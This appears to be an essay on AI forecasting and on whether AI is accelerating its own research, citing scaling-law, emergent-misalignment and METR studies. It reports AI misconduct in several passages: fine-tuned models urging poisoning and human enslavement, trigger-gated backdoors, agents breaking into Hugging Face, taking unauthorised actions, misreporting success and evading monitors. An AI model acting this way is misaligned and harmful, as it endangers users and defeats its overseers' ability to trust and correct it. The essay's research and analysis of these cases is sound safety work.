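One way to apply the discount is to multiply the time each forecast allows by a fixed factor. Simon expected a computer chess champion in 10 years and it took 40, which gives a factor of four. If Good's 1959 guess of 20 years was too short by the same factor, his machine would be due in 2039. Someone who in 2026 expects superintelligence in three years would have to wait until 2038. A single case cannot establish the right factor, but even a severe correction to a short forecast may delay the event by only a decade or so. Applied to Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, the same factor would move human-level machines from 2029 to 2101. The effect of a fixed discount therefore depends heavily on which forecast one starts with.

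Armstrong and Sotala instead recommended being much less certain about any date. Skeptics seldom mention that someone who thinks nobody can forecast AI also shouldn't be confident that superintelligence is far away. Suppose that someone's best guess for superintelligence is 2060, with a standard deviation of ten years. On a normal curve that excludes the years already passed, the chance that it arrives before 2035 is about 0.6%. If the poor record of forecasters persuades this person to triple the standard deviation, the chance rises to more than 8%.

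*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that claims about imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. The early pioneers were badly wrong about speed, but they did better than most of their contemporaries on direction, since machines now play chess, translate languages and prove theorems. Their record is a strong reason to doubt confident dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will eventually do a given kind of intellectual work.

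The most successful early skeptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, based his case on how AI programs worked rather than on the record of failed forecasts. In a 1965 report, he argued that the AI methods of the time would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus among five cases studied closely, and Muehlhauser reads it as taking a similar view. Dreyfus's objections applied to programs built from explicit rules, so they did not automatically apply to the neural networks that came later. A critic who had relied only on failed forecasts would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

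### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides disagree less about technology than about history. They call those who expect AI to transform society *transformationalists*, and contrast them with a looser group of *skeptics*. Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

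In their view, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time span one may forecast technology, and whether innovation will outpace bottlenecks. They illustrate the last question with three imaginary worlds. Innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks in a singularity, at the same pace in a steady state, and more slowly in stagnation.

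This explains much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis. They used some of the same data, and Kurzweil said that they differed only over how long the S-curves would take to level off. It also explains why the two sides can fail to address each other's arguments, since an economist who refuses to look more than ten years ahead and a futurist who begins with the Big Bang are discussing largely different evidence.

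But the questions are more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. For most purposes it does not matter whether a machine's intelligence is genuine, because a forecast about what machines will do can be right or wrong either way. Both r and the experiments on computing power roughly measure whether innovation outpaces bottlenecks in AI research. The answers are still uncertain, but both sides could learn more from a year of such experiments than they have from the history of coal.

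Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must defend a particular answer to all three questions. That burden is right for anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, but someone who gives it a 10% chance needs much less proof. A skeptic who is sure that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty is also making a long-range forecast.

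## Evidence on how often AI developers are surprised by their systems

Before an AI company starts a large training run, it has to guess what the run will produce. These forecasts look only months ahead and concern systems the forecasters are building, so they test the unpredictability claim more directly than guesses about the date of a singularity do. Developers can be wrong about both what a system will be able to do and how it will behave, but so far they have predicted abilities rather better than behavior.

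### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Its average error is its *loss*, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to model size, the amount of training text and computing power. Developers fit these formulas to small models and use them to forecast the loss of large ones, usually accurately.

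The loss is a poor guide to particular skills, however, because it averages over all kinds of text. A model that suddenly learned to multiply would make better predictions only in the few passages that contain multiplication, so its loss would barely change.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did well. A developer who had tested only the small models would have had no warning. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that some of these jumps disappear if researchers score the answers differently. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 35%,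 and at 99% it is 90%. Researchers who scored each digit separately would see steady progress and could predict roughly when models would start getting whole answers right.

This explains some of the jumps but not all, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, it jumped, fell as models grew, rose and then fell, varied too erratically to extrapolate, or showed no trend. Results on the same task could also differ between research groups. On a test of common-sense questions, performance followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which used fewer answer choices.

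*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a simple formula based on computing power accurately described performance on twelve popular benchmarks. The formula was simplest when the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed, but the paper also extends it to other ratios. It may still fail when developers change other parts of the training process, as they often do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that training after the main run can make models with similar computing budgets perform very differently. A company that enlarges its own model without changing much else is therefore far better placed to forecast the model's performance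 than an outsider who knows only how many chips the company bought.

Some of the apparent unpredictability was also due to crude forecasting tools. Six months after their skeptical paper, Lourie, Hu and Cho worked with two colleagues to train a neural network to forecast other networks' progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 1.99% in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula.

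### How well people forecast capabilities

People have also used their own judgment to forecast AI capabilities. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts in subjects such as AI and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than they had expected on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Expecting the world to change slowly probably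 helps forecasters on most subjects, but it would have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted that year's developments. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low by a factor of about two on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

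The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* examines how fast the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had grown. The growth rate was 1.04 times the rate predicted by the group's model and 0.66 times the rate in its originally published graph, which contained an error. Forecasters who grade themselves have some freedom to choose the more favorable comparison, but even the less favorable one shows only a modest error for a prediction that many people considered wild.

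A one-year forecast is easier than a three-year one, so these results don't prove that forecasters have improved. They also cover only skills that somebody thought to test. A forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still miss an ability that no benchmark measures, just as someone listing a machine's possible strategies may leave out the one it uses.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise about behaviour came from researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, who were testing whether language models could describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training it further on a small set of examples that taught it to write insecure code. When they asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. They then asked how well aligned it was, meaning how well its values matched human ones, and it answered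 40. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers began to wonder whether the model was right about itself. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, called the result "a totally accidental finding".

The training data consisted of 6,000 simple programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. None of the data concerned politics, violence or relations between people and machines. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and when somebody complained about a husband, it recommended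 muffins laced with antifreeze. On a larger set of questions, 5.9% of its answers were misaligned.

In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, their colleague Evans (2025) described other models the researchers trained to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on insecure code had almost none if the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves, and the model seems to have picked up on the apparent intention behind them. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

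Training a model to harm its users also made it harmful in other ways, a result that can seem obvious in hindsight. Before publishing, the team therefore gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, said that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome". One commentator claimed to have predicted it, but he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

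Yudkowsky thought the result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if teaching a model to write bad code also makes it malicious, good code and good conduct must be closely connected inside the model, and training that improves one may protect the other. He expected this connection to weaken in much more capable systems.

### How general the effect is

Other groups soon produced the same effect with different data. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any one of eight fields, including law, mathematics and car maintenance, caused broad misalignment.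 When a user asked the model trained on car advice for ways to get money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues also used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, roughly the concepts it works with, and checked which became more active after the bad training. One of these features is normally active on text by toxic characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed much of the bad behaviour. The feature sometimes became more active before the models' answers showed anything wrong, so developers could use it as an early warning. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that came from insecure code.

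These experiments used deliberately bad data, and the effect was weaker in more natural conditions. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on real programming tasks, the models did not become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the phenomenon as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, because seemingly minor properties of the training data could change the result.

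That brittleness makes emergent misalignment less alarming but harder to predict. Developers could plan for bad data if it always corrupted a model, but it does so only sometimes, depending on the format of the examples, so they have to test every case.

### Predicting misbehaviour before training

Evans ended his talk by asking whether researchers could predict behaviours like this in advance instead of discovering them by accident. By late 2026 they could, with some limitations.

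Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied which questions would bring out the bad behaviour. They fed the harmful training examples and 822 test questions into the original model and recorded its internal activity for each text as a point in an abstract space. Questions closer to the centre of the training examples tended to get more malicious answers after training. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly. This figure somewhat overstates how reliable a forecast about a single question would be, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each network that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that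 a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Developers usually face the harder question of whether a given set of data will cause a problem at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the data will make the failure clearly more common.

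Leading AI systems did badly when Chen and colleagues asked them directly for predictions. On a version of the test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, both close to chance. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting up the task. An AI auditor read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the failure was in general and how prone the model already was to it. This method was right 69.7% of the time when tested on new data and on models more capable than any used to fit the formula.

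An error rate of three in ten is far too high to rely on. The test also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the method to clean real training data, the models improved on such questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved any better in open conversation. The auditor, GPT-5, was also more capable than some of the models it assessed, including GPT-4.1. The result therefore shows that people with good tools can predict some failures of systems weaker than those tools, but not that they could do the same for a more capable system.

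### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 involved much more capable systems acting as agents. OpenAI agents in a security evaluation unexpectedly organised a multi-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. In the other incident, models took 19 unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute concluded that the incident had done no harm.

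The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plays down the OpenAI case in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He writes that a human at OpenAI launched the attack, that "it was a drill", and that neither a physical firewall nor the company's ordinary safeguards were in place. He thinks either one would have prevented the attack.

This is a good reply to the claim that the agents were uncontrollable, but a weaker one to the claim that they were unpredictable. Missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they went after another company. The analyst Brian Jackson, interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), separated the two claims more carefully. He said that the agents were trying to complete a task people had set, that they did so in a way the researchers had not anticipated, and that OpenAI could still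 shut them down.

Less dramatic cases are fairly common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both deception and actions beyond what the user had allowed. The list doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Nobody could have predicted which sessions those would be, but a company that knows these rates can expect about 20 cases of each kind in the next 1,000 sessions, provided that the agents and their tasks stay much the same.

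### Measuring conduct before release

Developers can also find out how a system behaves before they release it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

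The case is evidence for both sides. The tests worked, and the public never received the model. But OpenAI would hardly have planned a launch if it had expected the model to fail, so the result presumably surprised the people who trained it. They could measure the model's behavior once it existed, but they had not predicted it from its training. Measurement may be enough to protect the public if the model can do no harm during testing. After the July incident, OpenAI could no longer safely assume that, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must now pass before even the company's own staff can use it.

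Outsiders can also measure how AI models behave. Axios reports that only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions the UK AI Security Institute documented involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests like these can reveal differences between models, but the counts are hard to compare unless each model had the same number of chances to misbehave.

Even good tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something terrible in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, but the model will do it about 100 times in its first million tasks. Tests also depend on developers being able to see what the model is doing. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model respects restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, but that it has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and, under adversarial conditions, can sometimes evade the monitors that look for misbehaviour.

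### Surprise without superior intelligence

Yampolskiy's proof concerns machines smarter than any observer, so it doesn't apply to GPT-4o or to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. GPT-4o was not smarter than the researchers it surprised, who understood its bad answers at once. They had not foreseen how 6,000 examples would change a network of billions of numbers, because the process was too complex to trace. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable, but investigators could still work out afterwards what they had done and why. The agents' developers had trained them in a way that rewarded high scores, left out some safeguards, and not tested enough for what might follow.

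Wiener's older warning that learning machines could baffle their programmers fits these cases much better than Vinge's claim about superintelligence does, and the evidence since 2025 strongly supports Wiener's warning. It supports Vinge's claim only by analogy. If developers cannot foresee how systems they still understand will behave, they will presumably do no better with systems they cannot understand. The analogy is reasonable up to a point, since companies may well build a superintelligence with similar training methods and similar flaws. But engineers can fix flaws in training and testing, and a limit that came from superior intelligence would remain after they had done so.

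The analogy would be stronger if surprises became more common as systems became more capable, but the evidence on this is mixed. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen sets of training data, found no clear relationship with size. It also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single rate may be the wrong thing to compare. According to eWeek, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to respect safety restrictions than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

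All of these comparisons rely on people, or on AI systems that people trust, to recognise bad conduct. This is easy when a chatbot recommends antifreeze, but when no tester can follow a system's plan, a low rate of detected misconduct could mean either that the system behaves well or that the testers can't recognise its misconduct.

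## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Researchers estimated r, the returns to research, from years in which people did almost all the work of improving AI. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of that work for people to start measuring the feedback loop directly. Most of the public measurements come from one company, Anthropic, and they give good reason to think AI is speeding up research there. But an intelligence explosion also requires each speed-up to cause the next, and there is much less evidence for that.

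### Code, surveys and research tests

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on how much of its development work it had handed over to AI. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

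Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated from standard economic models that the figure implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but an agent may still write 300 lines where a careful programmer would write 100.

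In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model, Mythos Preview, compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean the company gains as much from AI as it would from having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Redwood thinks this is very unlikely.

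METR says the worst problem with such surveys is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected to the size and framing of the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Randomised trials would be more reliable, but they are getting harder to run. In a trial that METR described in February 2026, developers did not know beforehand whether they would be allowed to use AI on a task, and some avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, a trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

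Anthropic also has tests that do not rely on anyone's impressions. In one, it gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up by as much. Lambert already accepts that AI agents are good at improving a single number like this one.

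A more open-ended experiment gave Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is a serious limitation because the dispute over computing power depends partly on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

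### Choosing the next step

Skeptics often argue that AI can carry out research but lacks the judgment to direct it. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

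Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a model with mediocre judgment could win many of them. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both win rates hold more widely, a model would do as well as the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions left room for improvement.

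The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because it compares models on the same kind of decision. But with 129 cases, chance could easily move each figure by about eight points. The judge might also favour suggestions from other versions of Claude. It usually did not prefer the model's suggestion in the second set, which is some evidence against that bias.

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the June figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. A company planning to sell shares has an incentive to look fast, but Anthropic also published several facts that make it look slower. For example, its engineers could no longer review code as quickly as Claude produced it, which is a case of Amdahl's law.

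### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements that AI companies could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The most widely quoted result comes from the first measurement. Claude led fewer than 1% of Anthropic's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, as Basu (2026) reports in *AI's great divergence*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives the August share as 26%.

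The measurement separates work that AI performs from work that people perform, but people still supervised the tasks that Claude led. A quarter of the tasks is also not necessarily a quarter of the progress, since a company could give AI the easiest 26% and keep the few tasks that determine whether its next model is good.

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such dates depend heavily on the type of curve used. A straight line from 1% of tasks in February to 26% in August reaches half in February 2027, while an S-curve through the same two points would have reached half in October 2026.

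### METR's measurement of the pace

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because outsiders with access to internal data carried it out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

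METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress by the yearly rise in an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. It found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

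This estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, which is a broader claim than the index can support. The index also has no natural unit, so a doubling in points per year may not correspond to a doubling in anything else.

The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

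METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

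Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

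Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public was given a conclusion without the evidence. His example is from August, when Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In a confidential version that METR could read, the central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell whether it meant 1.97 or 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

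The two organisations also measured slightly different things. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic compared the speed of its research with the speed it would have had without AI, whereas METR compared it with its past speed. If the pace is 1.9 times the historical rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

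*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubled pace is more remarkable than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each supplies half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are both uncertain.

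Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms three times as fast without extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Under this model, Cotra's range becomes four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because several months of faster progress will also have used up the easier ideas sooner. That would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve, but this is another self-report with the usual weaknesses.

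Cotra's model assumes only a mild shortage of computing power, corresponding to ρ = 0, the most favourable value in Davidson's range. With ρ at −0.2, a threefold speed-up would take about 12 times the labour, and at −0.4 about 22 times. At −1 no amount of labour would be enough, because the pace of progress could at most double. If METR's result is roughly right and AI caused most of the increase, it is therefore evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. If the pace has risen only 1.3 times, the same calculation, before the adjustment for harder ideas, implies about 2.6 times the labour, which is compatible with all of these values of ρ.

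### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining one

If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, a one-off improvement in its tools might raise this to 20 points a year and keep it there. If better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, the company might gain 20 points in the first year, 30 in the second and 45 in the third. The first year looks the same in both cases, so METR's data, which cover about one year of faster progress, cannot yet show which is happening.

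If Cotra is right, even a steady 20 points a year would require some feedback. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs ever more research labour to sustain the faster pace, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before. AI would therefore have to contribute more each year just to stop progress from slowing. An explosion would require its contribution to grow faster still, which is the condition that r is above 1.

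AI progress has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, it found that the data fit two trends well, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. A skeptic could reasonably attribute the latest acceleration to another new method whose benefits will also run out, but METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of the earlier acceleration, and the new doubling comes on top of it.

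One unusual model may also be distorting the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could fit a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress, but the unreleased models stay on the faster trend. Including the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

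According to Basu, METR also saw confidential evidence that the acceleration itself may be increasing, and found no clear obstacle to keeping up the present pace for another year. The case for a self-sustaining process depends on evidence of increasing acceleration, but outsiders cannot examine what METR saw.

Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would help settle the matter. If the pace had risen again without faster growth in staff or computing power, a one-off improvement would be an unlikely explanation. A company could get an answer sooner by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others last year's, although judging by METR's experience with developers, the teams with the older model would probably object. If each new model widened the gap between the teams by more than the last one did, the feedback would be getting stronger.

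AI may also be speeding up its own development by helping to design chips. Basu reports that OpenAI's models helped the chip maker AMD do a year of design work in less than five months, and that Google's models reduced weeks of chip-layout work to hours. This could eventually ease the shortage of computing power, though manufacturers still have to make the chips. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which it compares to giving every researcher an extra, highly capable engineer. That is a large benefit, but reaching the threshold does not show that self-improvement can sustain itself.

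### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that expected dates had become only slightly earlier. At that time Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

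In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for five months later. They said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

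The new forecast depends on METR's figures, which are uncertain. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times what it was and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is multiplying progress by 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a multiplier between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. A figure within that range would have given forecasters much less reason to revise their forecasts.

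Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He was speaking as a private citizen, and his estimate assumes that development continues on its current course.

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge and that even the lower one called for serious planning. The novelist Ramez Naam had made a more skeptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

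Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a reader who uses AI constantly at work and sees nothing like the acceleration Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who replies that AI companies have stronger models than the public and run them with vastly more computing power. If so, a customer's experience is weak evidence about research inside the companies, but outsiders then have to rely heavily on whatever the companies allow METR to publish.

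### Whether the singularity has begun

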